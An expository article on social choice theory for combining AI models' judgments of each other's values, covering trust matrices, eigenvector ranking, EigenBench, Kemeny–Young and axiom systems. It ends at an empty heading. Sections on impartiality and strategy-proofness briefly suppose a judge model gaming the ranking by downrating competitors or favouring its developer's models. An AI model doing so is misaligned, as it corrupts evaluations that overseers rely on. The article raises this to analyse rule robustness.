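# Axioms for combining AI models' judgments of each other's values

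## What is being combined when AI models judge each other's values?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, differ in the values their answers express. For example, one model may refuse a request that another grants, or comfort a user whom another would correct. Developers and researchers list the values they want in a document called a constitution, then check how well each model's answers fit it. People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so AI models now do much of this checking. When several models act as judges, they won't always agree, so some rule has to combine their verdicts into one score for each model being judged.

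Rules of this kind belong to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences or judgments into a collective result. The theory developed around elections. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) apply it to AI benchmarks, treating each test or metric as a voter.

When models judge each other, the voters are also the candidates. In *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025), a pool of models answers a set of prompts, then each model compares answers from the pool with the constitution and reports which fit it better. *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2008), written with web pages that link to each other in mind, describes how a vote for b may also affect how much to trust b's own report about c when voters and candidates are the same. A rule for combining the judgments could therefore give extra weight to the votes of a highly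 rated model, whereas a popular candidate in an ordinary election gets no extra ballots.

AI judges can read the same constitution differently, so it is a less reliable standard than the answer key to a mathematics benchmark. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave three AI judges the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.42, and much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The scenarios forced trade-offs between values, so the judges would probably agree more on everyday requests, but an answer key would be most useful in hard cases. In *GIM* (2026),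 a benchmark of mixed reasoning tasks, five AI judges agreed most on quantitative reasoning (0.868 on Cohen's kappa, a related measure) and least on a category of subjective constraints (0.682).

### From verdicts to a trust matrix

Suppose the pool consists of three models, A, B and C. Draw each as a point, and draw an arrow from judge i to candidate j whose weight is the share of i's approval that goes to j. A judge that approves of its own answers has an arrow back to itself. The same weights, set out with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, form the trust matrix T:

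| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *Column average* | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| *Eigenvector score* | 8/21 ≈ 0.381 | 7/21 ≈ 0.333 | 6/21 ≈ 0.286 |

Each judge's row sums to 1, so lenient and severe judges have the same total approval to distribute. This discards information about how good or bad a judge rates the models overall. A judge that rates all three models as equally admirable and one that rates all three as equally appalling both have a row of thirds. Scores built on such a matrix are comparative, so a model can score high even if every model in the pool is bad.

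The simplest rule averages each column, so that every judge counts equally. The eigenvector rule lets a judge's approval count in proportion to that judge's own score. The definition is circular:

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij, or in matrix notation t = tT.

For A, the right-hand side is (8 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2)/21 = 8/21, which matches A's score. One can also reach the scores step by step, by starting every model at a third and having each judge repeatedly pass its score along its arrows. The first round produces the column averages. The second gives 0.377, 0.333 and 0.290 for A, B and C, the third gives 0.380, 0.333 and 0.287, and each further round removes 70% of the remaining distance to the eigenvector scores. A's score rises because weight moves from C, which gives A only 0.2, to A, which gives itself 0.5. B's score stays the same because A and C both give it 0.3.

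*Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) traces the idea to chess, where Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed in 1873 to rescore each player by adding up the scores of the opponents that player had beaten. Edmund Landau noticed that the ranking depended on how many times one repeated the rescoring, and in 1895 he replaced the repetition with an equation. In 1949, John Seeley, who was studying how people rate each other, added the requirement that each row of ratings sum to 1.

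### Why the circular equation has one answer

If the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every model to every other, the equation has exactly one solution in which the scores sum to 1, and all of those scores are positive. This is not automatic, since an equation that defines scores in terms of scores could have no solution or many. The result follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, but it can be explained without matrix algebra.

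At least one set of scores stays the same when passed along the arrows. Each row sums to 1, so a pass never changes the total score. If we average each model's scores over the first n rounds, one more pass changes that average only by the difference between the model's latest and starting scores, divided by n. This change shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the averages approach scores that a further pass leaves unchanged.

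Suppose some solution gave a model a score of zero. Every judge that approves of this model at all would also need a score of zero, because otherwise the model would have a positive score. The same holds for the judges that approve of those judges, and so on back along the arrows. Since the arrows connect all the models, every score would be zero, which is impossible if the scores sum to 1.

Two different solutions cannot exist either. If they did, one could subtract a multiple of the second from the first, choosing the largest multiple that leaves no score negative. The remainder would still satisfy the equation, and at least one of its scores would be zero, so by the previous argument all of them would be zero. The first solution would then be a multiple of the second, and since both sum to 1, they would be the same.

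The proviso matters because, if A and B approve only of each other, and C and D only of each other, every division of the total between the two pairs solves the equation. If no judge, C included, approves of C, then C scores zero and its opinion of the others has no weight. *Axioms for Centrality* (2013) gives a similar warning about eigenvector scores on graphs that are not strongly connected. The three-model example avoids both problems because all its entries are positive.

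### Known answers or axioms

In that example, the averages and the eigenvector scores put the models in the same order, but the two rules can disagree. If the rows are instead A (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), B (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and C (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the column averages are 0.533, 0.267 and 0.200, which puts B second. The eigenvector scores are 45/81, 17/81 and 19/81, which puts C second. All three judges rate A highest, so the eigenvector rule gives A's opinion more than half of the total weight, and A prefers C to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* starts from the same problem in elections, where different methods can pick different winners from identical ballots, and discusses what criteria should decide between them.

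One possible criterion for a voting rule is how often it finds the right answer. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) and *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives* (Chierichetti, 2011) both separate two kinds of voting problem. In the first, there is a best option but voters' judgments of it are noisy, and theorists can work out which rule will often find it for a given kind of noise. In the second, people want different things, so there is no error to minimise, and theorists have traditionally argued about axioms instead.

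When peer judgments are treated as estimates of a truth, they can do well in tests against known answers. *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) had twelve models write analogies and grade one another, and weighted the judges of factual accuracy by an eigenvector method. The final ratings correlated at 0.98 with the models' results on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written questions with an answer key. So peer judgments can recover something real without using a key. But Nordfors allows this weighting only where competent judges agree because they recognize the truth. On matters of taste, agreement reflects shared convention, and the same weights would "launder conformity into competence". Success on science questions is therefore weak evidence for using such a rule to rank models on kindness.

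Human verdicts can serve as a substitute answer key. *MedConstBench* (2026), which scores models under constitutions for medical ethics, used the mean of three annotators on 100 items. A single AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with that mean; several judges together reached 0.76, close to the 0.79 agreement among the annotators themselves. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) went further and used human rankings to choose the rule for combining judgments. It adopted Kemeny–Young, which returns the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the judges, because the results matched the human rankings better than those of the other candidate rules. These comparisons are useful for checking whether AI judges still read a text as people ordinarily would. But they also make the annotators' judgments the standard. Other people might judge differently and favour a different rule,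 and the correlation doesn't show whose values should count.

An axiom is a property that a rule must have for every possible set of judgments, including those nobody has yet observed. One can argue for an axiom without knowing which model is best. Altman and Tennenholtz distinguish two uses of axioms. The first is to find a set of axioms that a given rule alone satisfies, which shows what people have accepted by using that rule. The second is to write down desirable axioms and check whether any rule satisfies them all. Neither use shows that the judges are reliable. If every model misreads the constitution in the same way, a rule that satisfies desirable axioms will still reproduce the misreading.

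### The axioms

*Anonymity* means that relabelling the models changes only the labels. An ordinary election needs two axioms for this, which Altman and Tennenholtz define separately. One requires that it not matter who cast which ballot, and the other, neutrality, requires that the candidates' names not matter. When every voter is also a candidate, renaming a model moves its row and column together, so the two axioms merge into one, which *The Axiomatic Approach to Ranking Systems* (Altman 2007) calls isomorphism. Isomorphism is weaker than the two electoral axioms together. Suppose A and B in the three-model example exchange rows but keep their columns. The column averages stay the same, but A's eigenvector score falls from 0.381 to 0.377 because eigenvector ranking depends on which model made which judgments. Requiring both electoral axioms would therefore exclude eigenvector ranking.

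*Blinding*, which means keeping a judge from seeing which model wrote an answer, is a feature of the procedure and not of the rule that combines the judgments. A rule can treat all models alike even if the judges know who wrote every answer, and blinding the judges doesn't prevent a rule from counting A's vote twice.

"Transitivity" has more than one meaning in this field. A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers j to k and k to m, it also prefers j to m. A judge that compares answers two at a time may violate this, but the violation can't appear in the trust matrix, because the numbers in a row can always be ordered from highest to lowest. A *transitive ranking* is a final order without cycles. Any rule that gives each model a number produces one, but a majority vote on each pair of models can produce a cycle.

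Under *endorsement transitivity*, a model endorsed by higher-ranked judges ranks above one endorsed by the same number of lower-ranked judges. Altman and Tennenholtz define this precisely for yes-or-no endorsements. If each endorser of j can be paired with a different endorser of k that ranks at least as high, then k must rank at least as high as j. It must rank strictly higher if some endorser of k outranks its partner or is left over. So if a endorses b and b endorses c, the order from highest to lowest is c, b, a. Their weak form applies only when paired endorsers have endorsed the same number of models. PageRank, Google's eigenvector rule for web pages, satisfies only the weak form because it splits a page's vote among all the pages it links to.

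*Unanimity* means that model j ranks above model k if every judge whose verdict counts for both prefers j to k. It does not determine the ranking of any pair in the three-model example, where C prefers itself to both others and B rates A and itself equally.

*Independence* means that the order of two models does not depend on judgments about other models or on their presence. In economist Kenneth Arrow's version, only the judges' comparisons of j with k may affect the order of j and k. Under ranked independence, the order depends only on how the endorsers of j and k rank relative to each other, whoever they are. No rule for pools of every size can satisfy both ranked independence and even weak endorsement transitivity. In another variant, adding a model to the pool or removing one leaves the order of the rest unchanged.

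*Self-judgment exclusion* means that a model's judgments of its own answers do not count. In the matrix, the diagonal entries become zero and the other entries in each row increase so that the row still sums to 1. A's row becomes (0, 0.6, 0.4). *Impartiality* is the stronger requirement that a model's judgments cannot change its own result at all. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) points out that exclusion does not guarantee impartiality, because a model that cannot rate itself can still improve its own result by giving its competitors lower ratings.

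*Strategy-proofness* means that no judge can get an outcome it likes better by misreporting. *Impartial ranking of peers* (Holzman and Moulin, 2011) treats this as equivalent to impartiality because it assumes that each judge cares only about its own rank. A judge that also cared how its developer's other models ranked could benefit from misreporting even under an impartial rule.

*Clone-robustness* means that adding copies of a model does not change how the original models rank. Developers release families of closely related models, and a rule without this property may reward whoever enters the most of them.

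An *outside judge*, such as a person or an unranked model, is not a candidate, so it has a row in the table but no column. If all the judges are outsiders, impartiality holds automatically because no ranked model does any judging. However, the equation t = tT no longer applies, because the judges have no scores with which to weight their verdicts.

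## How are models' value judgments turned into scores today?

The three-model example started from a finished trust matrix. Real judges don't give the share of their approval that goes to each candidate, so the shares must be estimated from many separate verdicts on pairs of answers. EigenBench, which Chang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, estimates them with a statistical model and then applies the eigenvector rule.

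### Collecting the verdicts

EigenBench needs a pool of models, a constitution and a set of scenarios. Models in the pool can be instructed to adopt a persona, such as a Taoist assistant. Chang and colleagues wrote constitutions for universal kindness, deep ecology and conservatism, each listing criteria for preferring one answer to another. Most of their scenarios are open-ended questions from the forum r/AskReddit.

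In each round, the program picks a scenario, two models to answer it and one model to judge. The answering models receive the scenario and an instruction to stay in character and not mention being an AI. The program doesn't show them the constitution or tell them that their answers will be judged. The judge receives the constitution but not the names of the models. It first writes a separate reflection on each answer, then reads both answers and both reflections and picks the first answer, the second or a tie. It can give a separate verdict on each criterion, so one comparison under the kindness constitution can yield eight verdicts.

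In an example from Chang and colleagues, the scenario was a question about how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 answered with a joke about people tripping over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse, while Grok 4 answered with a musing set under the stars. The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged the first answer to be mocking and chose the second for its compassion and goodwill.

AI judges often favour an answer because it comes first or last, so EigenBench shows the judge every pair in both orders. If the judge picks j in one order and k in the other, EigenBench records two ties. If it picks j once and declares a tie once, EigenBench keeps both verdicts. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore produce only ties. The reflections also reduce this bias. When Chang and colleagues tested five small models as judges, with ties not allowed, the order decided the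 verdict in 32% of pairs on average without reflections and 21% with them.

### From verdicts to shares of trust

Chang and colleagues fill in the trust matrix by fitting a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into strengths, with Davidson's 1970 extension for ties. One could instead count how often each judge prefers each model, but each combination of a judge and a pair of models may have few verdicts, because the number of combinations grows roughly with the cube of the pool's size, from 50 for five models to 1,575 for fifteen.

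The fit gives each candidate j a list of d numbers, v_j, which they call its disposition. It gives each judge i a list of the same length, u_i, called its lens, which describes how much weight the judge puts on each aspect of a disposition. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products gives u_i · v_j, and the strength of candidate j in the eyes of judge i is

s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j).

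Each judge also has a tie propensity λ_i. When judge i compares j with k, the three possible verdicts have probabilities in the proportions

j wins : k wins : tie = s_ij : s_ik : λ_i √(s_ij s_ik).

Suppose d = 2, with the first number capturing warmth and the second frankness. (The fit determines the aspects but doesn't name them.) Model A has disposition (1.39, 0), B has (0, 1.39) and C has (0, 0). A judge with lens (1, 0) counts only warmth, and since exp(1.39) ≈ 4, it gives A, B and C strengths of 4, 1 and 1. A judge with lens (0, 1) gives them 1, 4 and 1. Both judges apply the same constitution, but the first rates A as following it best and the second rates B. With d = 1, judges could differ in how strongly they respond to a single scale, but not in which aspects they count.

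Chang and colleagues choose the dimension d that best predicts verdicts left out of the fit. The best d is often N, the number of models, but d = 2 does almost as well. In a pool of 25 model-persona combinations, a single dimension captured most of the signal, which suggests that these judges interpreted kindness in largely the same way.

The next step turns strengths into shares of trust:

T_ij = [s_ij + ½ λ_i Σ_{k≠j} √(s_ij s_ik)] / [the sum of the same expression over all candidates].

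T_ij is the probability that judge i would choose model j's answer if it read answers from all N models and picked the best, tossing a coin when two answers tied for best. For the judge that sees strengths of 4, 1 and 1, a tie propensity of 2 gives shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, compared with 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 without ties. So a judge that often declares ties spreads its trust more evenly. The formula still preserves each judge's order, because j gets a larger share than k whenever s_ij is larger than s_ik.

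All the strengths are positive, so every entry of T is positive too, which guarantees that t = tT has exactly one solution. Finally, EigenBench converts each score to the scale that chess players know as Elo:

Elo_j = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j).

A model with an average share of trust gets an Elo score of 1500, and one with ten times the average share gets 1900. In the three-model example, the scores of 8/21, 7/21 and 6/21 become 1523, 1500 and 1473. Elo scores from different pools are not directly comparable, because 1500 stands for the average share in a particular pool.

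Chang and colleagues also interpret the eigenvector score more concretely, as a rotating judgeship. The current judge reads every model's answer to a new scenario and picks the model that answered best, possibly itself, as the next judge. The score t_j is the long-run fraction of rounds in which model j is the judge. In the three-model example, A judges 8 rounds out of 21. It reappoints itself half the time, so its terms last two rounds on average. This arrangement assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also a better judge of other models' behaviour, which Chang and colleagues state as the premise of their method.

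### Does a model judge its own answers?

The self-reappointments raise the question of whether EigenBench's judges see their own answers. Under the procedure as written, they often do, without being told which answers are theirs. In both the text and the pseudocode, Chang and colleagues draw the judge at random from all N models and require only that the two answers come from different models. In one figure caption, "a third model" does the judging, but no step in the procedure enforces this. A randomly drawn judge wrote one of the two answers with probability 2/N, which is 40% in a pool of five and 25% in a pool of eight.

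Even if the caption were right, the matrix would still contain self-trust. Every model i has both a lens u_i and a disposition v_i, so the fit produces a value of u_i · v_i, and hence of T_ii, even if i never judged itself. When d is small, the other verdicts largely determine this value. The fit infers v_i from how other models judge i's answers and u_i from how i judges theirs, so T_ii predicts how much i would like answers such as its own. When d = N, the lenses and dispositions can produce any table of strengths, so without self-judgments any number on the diagonal would fit the data equally well. Anyone running EigenBench without self-judgments should therefore remove the diagonal as well, or at least keep d small.

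### What the scores have shown

Chang and colleagues ranked eight models on three constitutions and computed 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which recomputes the scores on random resamples of the data. An earlier run with five models used 24,000 comparisons over 1,000 AskReddit questions for each constitution. In that run, the scores on kindness were 1563 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1533 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 1478 for GPT-4.1, 1471 for Grok 4 and 1420 for DeepSeek v3, so Gemini's approval counted about 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek's.

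The models' ratings of themselves differed from their EigenBench scores. When the researchers asked each model to rate itself from 1 to 7 on the kindness criteria, Grok gave itself a 7 and Claude gave itself a 6.13, the lowest self-rating in the pool. On conservatism, the order of the self-ratings was exactly the reverse of the EigenBench order. So EigenBench scores don't simply reproduce what models think of themselves. But the scores do depend on the scenarios. With prompts that volunteers had written for the OpenAssistant project, Grok moved from fourth to second on kindness and Claude fell from second to third.

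Another run compared four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, on criteria from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on both, scoring 1532 on Anthropic's criteria and 1563 on OpenAI's. It may follow OpenAI's principles better than OpenAI's own models do, but judges could also produce this result by applying a general idea of a good answer and paying little attention to either document, because both sets of criteria reward being honest, harmless and considerate.

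To separate a model's own character from its instructions, Chang and colleagues gave each of five models five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. All 25 combinations judged each other on kindness. The choice of model explained 21% of the variance in the scores, and the researchers attribute the other 79% to the persona. This shows that the scores change when a model's behaviour is deliberately changed, as a measure of values should. It is weaker evidence that each model has its own character. The 79% is all the variance that differences between the models' averages don't explain, so it includes estimation error and cases where a persona affects one model more than another. If the 25 scores were shuffled at random, the choice of model would still explain about 17% (4/24) of the variance on average. That baseline is too high if the personas affect every model similarly,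 so the 21% may still reflect real character, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell. They also depend on the choice of personas. Three of the five prompts use the word "kind" or "compassionate", and a different set might have changed the scores much less.

Chang and colleagues also compared AI judges with seven human volunteers. In the fitted model, the average distance was 0.3133 between two humans and 0.3130 between a human and an AI judge. They conclude that the AI judgments align closely with human ones. However, the human average covers 49 pairs, seven of which pair a person with themselves and have a distance of zero. Without those seven, the average is about 0.366, so the volunteers were on average closer to the AI judges than to each other.

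This is what one would expect from any judge near the middle of the human range. If people's opinions lie around a circle, the centre is closer to each opinion than the opinions typically are to each other, even if nobody holds the opinion at the centre. The comparison makes it unlikely that the AI judges interpret kindness in a way these seven volunteers would find alien. It doesn't show how other people interpret kindness, or whether the AI judges represent the minority views among the seven.

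For the last test, Chang and colleagues ran 15 models through the pipeline on 448 questions from the science benchmark GPQA, without giving any of them the answer key. The resulting ranking put 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the opposite order to their actual accuracy. That is a Kendall correlation of 1 − 24/105 ≈ 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings. A correlation this high would almost never happen by chance.

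The eigenvector rule may have contributed little to this match. The trust scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, and equal weights would each be 0.067, so the rule was close to a simple average of the judges. Chang and colleagues give no comparison with equal weights, which might have done just as well. Like Nordfors's result on GPQA, this match is weak evidence about values, so it can't confirm the premise that kind models are good judges of kindness.

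### Other rules in use

ValueArena (2026), the public leaderboard built on EigenBench, computes Elo ratings from Bradley–Terry–Davidson strengths instead of from the eigenvector, as the published method does. It uses the eigenvector step only to give each judge a trust score, which is based on how far the judge's verdicts agree with the fitted order and mixes in an equal share for every judge. The site also shifts all the ratings so that three reference models average 1500 in every run, which doesn't change the order. According to the site's notes, when all the judges lean the same way, their agreement "still shows up as 'truth'".

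*LLMs Judge Themselves* uses no trust weights. Each of six models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, ranks the shuffled, anonymous answers to a question, including its own. For each question, the Kemeny–Young rule then finds the order with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a judge ranks a pair of answers the other way round. In the earlier example, where the averages and the eigenvector scores put different models second, all three judges ranked A first, B and C both put B second, and A put C second. The order A, B, C has one disagreement and A, C, B has two, so Kemeny–Young returns A, B, C, as the column averages did.

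The study measured general quality, not values, and it gives only weak evidence that Kemeny–Young is better than the alternatives. On one set of questions, Kemeny–Young's rankings had a mean Pearson correlation with human rankings of 0.367, the highest of the rules tested. On Kendall's measure, Dodgson's rule scored slightly higher than Kemeny–Young, 0.370 to 0.362. These gaps are tiny compared with the variation between questions, which had a standard deviation of 0.54 on Pearson's measure and about 0.35 on Kendall's. The match with human rankings was also weaker on subjective tasks such as creative writing, which are the most similar to judging values.

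*LLMs Judge Themselves* produces an overall ranking by averaging each model's position over the questions. This is a different rule from the one that produces the consensus on each question, and it has different properties. Suppose the consensus on two questions is A, B, C, D and on a third it is B, C, D, A. A ranks above B on two of the three questions, but B ranks higher overall because its average position is 1.67 and A's is 2.

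Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give judges unequal weight, but for a different reason from EigenBench's. Each candidate has one score s_j, shared by all judges, and each judge k has a positive number γ_k called its discrimination. The probability that judge k prefers i to j is

σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

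If two models' scores differ by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.1 does so 52% of the time. The fit estimates all the scores and γ values together, so the judge with γ = 0.1 has little influence on the ranking. A judge's own score doesn't affect its weight, so judges can be candidates or outsiders. Apart from ties, this is the same model as EigenBench's with d = 1, where the lens is a single number that works like γ. But Xu and colleagues rank the models directly by score, without an eigenvector step.

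In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a standard model that treated all judges alike gave biased scores. More data narrowed its 95% confidence intervals without removing the bias, so the intervals missed the true scores more and more often. The judge-aware model's intervals contained the true scores close to 95% of the time. The researchers generated the data from the judge-aware model, so the simulations show what goes wrong if judges differ only in sensitivity, but not whether judges of values differ only in that way. A judge that takes kindness to mean frankness, for example, might reliably reverse the other judges' verdicts. Because γ must be positive, the model can at best set such a judge's γ close to zero, which treats the judge as if it were guessing at random. Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures sensitivity to the ranking the model has learned, not correctness.

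### What each rule takes for granted

None of these methods starts from axioms, but each of them decides questions that the axioms are about.

| | EigenBench | *LLMs Judge Themselves* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's weight depends on | how judges rate its answers | nothing, all weights are equal | how well its verdicts track the shared scores |
| Information used | estimated strength of preference | order only | how often each judge prefers each model |
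| A judge with an unusual reading | can have its own lens | counts as one vote | looks insensitive |
| Verdicts on own answers | count | count | can count if judges are candidates |

The rules differ most in how they weight judges. EigenBench gives more weight to endorsements from high-scoring models, which builds in a form of endorsement transitivity but violates the electoral requirement that it not matter who cast which ballot. Kemeny–Young and the judge-aware model both meet that requirement. If two judges exchanged all their verdicts, Kemeny–Young would return the same order, and the judge-aware model would only swap the two judges' values of γ.

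None of the three rules excludes self-judgments by design, and none is impartial when the judges are also candidates. All three violate Arrow's version of independence, in different ways. Under the eigenvector rule, verdicts about a third model change the weight of that model's verdict on j and k. In the judge-aware model, a judge's verdicts about a third model affect that judge's γ and therefore the weight of its verdict on j and k. Kemeny–Young keeps the weights fixed, but when majorities form a cycle, verdicts about the third model can determine where the rule breaks the cycle.

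Each rule also returns a single order meant to serve all users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) drops this assumption because some users want caution and others want creativity or detail. It looks for a set of top models such that no large enough group of users would prefer an excluded model to every model in the set. A constitution narrows this kind of disagreement because all the judges apply the same text. EigenBench still gives each judge its own lens, since judges may read that text differently, but the eigenvector then combines their judgments into one score per model.

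## Which axioms single out eigenvector ranking?

Chang and colleagues prefer the eigenvector rule to a plain average of the judges because some models may be better judges of kindness, just as some may be kinder. That is a reason to give judges unequal weight, but many rules do that. A characterization theorem is more specific because it shows that exactly one rule satisfies a given list of axioms, so anyone who accepts all the axioms has to accept that rule. One half of the proof checks that the rule satisfies every axiom, and the other half, which is usually harder, shows that no other rule does.

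Economists and computer scientists have proved several such theorems for the rule t = tT, mostly for ranking academic journals or web pages. They call the rule the invariant method, Katz prestige or PageRank without damping.

### Journals that cite each other

*The Measurement of Intellectual Influence* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2004) ranks journals by their citations. An arrow from one journal to another stands for the citations the first makes to the second. The paper proves that four axioms single out the invariant method, which also adjusts for the number of articles each journal publishes. If all journals publish equally many, this method is the rule t = tT. A sceptical reply with the same main title (Serrano, 2004) explains each axiom and counts anonymity as a fifth.

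*Invariance to citation intensity* means that the length of a journal's reference lists doesn't affect the scores. If B cites A four times and C twice, the scores are the same as if B cited A forty times and C twenty times.

*Invariance to splitting* means that if a journal divides into two identical halves, each half gets half the score and the other journals keep theirs. In the three-model example, suppose C splits into C₁ and C₂, which both judge as C did, and every judge divides C's share equally between them. The scores go from 8, 7 and 6 (out of 21) to 8, 7, 3 and 3. Entering a copy of a model in EigenBench is not a split of this kind, because the copy receives a share of its own.

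*Weak homogeneity* requires that in a pool of two journals, the relative scores depend only on how much each journal cites the other. *Weak consistency* requires that if we remove a journal from a larger pool and redirect the citations it received to the journals it cited, the relative scores of the remaining journals stay the same.

Together these two axioms leave very few possible rules. If C is removed from the three-model example, two fifths of any approval for C goes to A and three fifths to B, because C gave 0.2 to A and 0.3 to B. Judge A's 0.2 for C becomes 0.08 for A and 0.12 for B, so A's row becomes (0.58, 0.42). B's row becomes (0.48, 0.52). The natural solution for two models is to score each in proportion to what it gets from the other, which gives A and B scores in the ratio 0.48 to 0.42, or 8 to 7. Removing B instead gives A and C a ratio of 8 to 6. The two-model case therefore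 determines the scores 8, 7 and 6, and the same argument extends from three models to four and so on. *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments* (Slutzki and Volij, 2002) uses this kind of induction for a related rule.

Consistency is much weaker than a requirement that the ranking survive the removal of a model. If we reran the evaluation without C, judge A would not use C's opinions to reassign the 0.2 it had given C. It would divide its trust between itself and B in its original proportions, 0.5 to 0.3, which gives a row of (0.625, 0.375). B's row would be (0.5, 0.5), and the ratio of A's score to B's would change from 8:7 to 4:3. For AI judges, then, the axiom requires a removed model's opinions to keep determining how the approval that other models gave it is redistributed, which is strange if those models have opinions of their own.

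### Should a severe judge and a generous judge have equal say?

Invariance to citation intensity justifies making each row of the trust matrix sum to 1. Was and Skibski (2021), in *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities*, call the same property Edge Multiplication and contrast it with an alternative. Suppose A and B endorse only each other, but A hands out four units of approval and B one. If each judge's approvals are scaled to a total of 1, the two models tie. A different rule, which network researchers call eigenvector centrality, uses the raw amounts, so each model's score is proportional to the sum of its endorsements weighted by the endorsers' scores. It gives B twice A's score because A hands out more approval than B does.

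Eigenvector centrality satisfies Edge Compensation instead. If a model's outgoing approvals double and its incoming approvals halve, its own score halves and no other model's score changes. Unlike under Edge Multiplication, the scale on which a judge expresses approval therefore matters.

The case for Edge Multiplication is obvious on the web, where links are free and a page could otherwise gain influence by adding thousands of them. For AI judges, the case depends on why some are more severe than others. If a judge just uses the scale differently from the others, scaling the rows corrects for that. But suppose two judges each mark 100 answers by A and 100 by B as acceptable or not. The severe judge accepts one answer by A and none by B, while the generous judge accepts all 100 of A's and 99 of B's. Each accepts one more answer from A than from B. After scaling, the severe judge's row is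 (1, 0) and the generous judge's is (0.503, 0.497), so the severe judge has far more influence on the order even though both rows have the same total.

EigenBench avoids this problem by collecting comparisons, which don't record how many answers a judge would accept. Its judges can still differ in how often they declare ties. A judge that can hardly tell the models apart has a nearly flat row, so it gives out its full allotment of approval but adds almost the same amount to every score and has almost no effect on which model comes first. That seems right if the models really are alike, but less so if the judge is careful and the other judges are overconfident.

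### Approval that passes through other models

Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, wanted axioms that anyone could check on a drawing, without arithmetic. In their setting, a page either endorses another page or doesn't, and a page that endorses several others divides its weight equally among them. One of their five axioms is isomorphism, this setting's form of anonymity. Each of the other four compares the ranking before and after a change to the graph. The arrows below can be part of a larger graph.

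| Axiom | Before | After | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self edge | A → B, B → A | A also endorses A | A rises above any model it tied with; the order of the others stays the same |
| Vote by committee | A → B, A → C | A → P, A → Q; P and Q each endorse B and C | the original models keep their order |
| Collapsing | D → A, E → B; A → F, B → F | D → A, E → A; A → F | all models except A and B keep their order |
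| Proxy | D → P, E → P; P → F, P → G; D and E tie | D → F, E → G | all models except P keep their order |

Collapsing applies only if the two merged models endorse the same models, share no endorsers and don't endorse each other or themselves. Proxy applies only if the intermediary endorses as many models as endorse it, and its endorsers all rank equally and endorse no other model.

Altman and Tennenholtz proved that these axioms leave only one possible order. A small graph shows their method. In it, A endorses B and C, B endorses A, and C endorses A and B. To compare A with B, we remove C. The axioms let us multiply all of a model's endorsements by the same number, using extra models placed along the arrows so that two models can have several connections. We give A two arrows to B and two to C, so C now receives two arrows and sends out two. Proxy lets us remove C and join the ends, so that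 one arrow from A leads back to A and the other to B. A now has three arrows to B and one to itself, and B has one arrow to A.

We then triple B's arrow, so that each model has three arrows to the other. The only remaining difference is that A has an arrow to itself. If B had one too, the graph would be symmetrical, and the isomorphism axiom would require A and B to tie. By the self-edge axiom, adding that arrow would raise B relative to A. Since this would only bring B level with A, B must rank below A without it. The eigenvector scores also put A above B, with 4/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 2/9 for C.

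The construction also shows that A ranks above B because some of the approval A gives returns to A without passing through B. This is a natural sign of importance on the web, but less obviously a sign of kindness.

#### The self-edge axiom

This axiom requires that endorsing itself help a model's ranking, so anyone who wants to exclude self-endorsements must drop the axiom in this form. But Altman and Tennenholtz point out that self-endorsement isn't essential to their theorem. A's arrow to itself can be replaced with a new model A′ that A endorses and that endorses only A. If A and B previously endorsed only each other, the scores become 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and A′. So even when self-endorsements are banned, a model can get a similar advantage if it endorses another model that endorses only it.

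#### Vote by committee

A judge should not gain influence by delegating, but under a plain average it would. If A endorses B and C, it gives B half a vote, whereas ten delegates who repeat A's opinion would give B five votes. The eigenvector rule passes A's weight through the delegates, so B gains the same amount from A's endorsement either way. This argument is strong where anyone can add voters, but weaker where one evaluator chooses the whole pool and can refuse to admit the delegates.

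#### Collapsing

Under the eigenvector rule, two judges with identical verdicts count for as much as one judge with the supporters of both. This is attractive if the two are near-copies. But if developers with different data and methods trained them separately, their agreement that an answer is cruel is better evidence than either verdict alone. The rule gives that agreement no extra weight, because the second judge adds only the weight that its own supporters give it.

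#### Proxy

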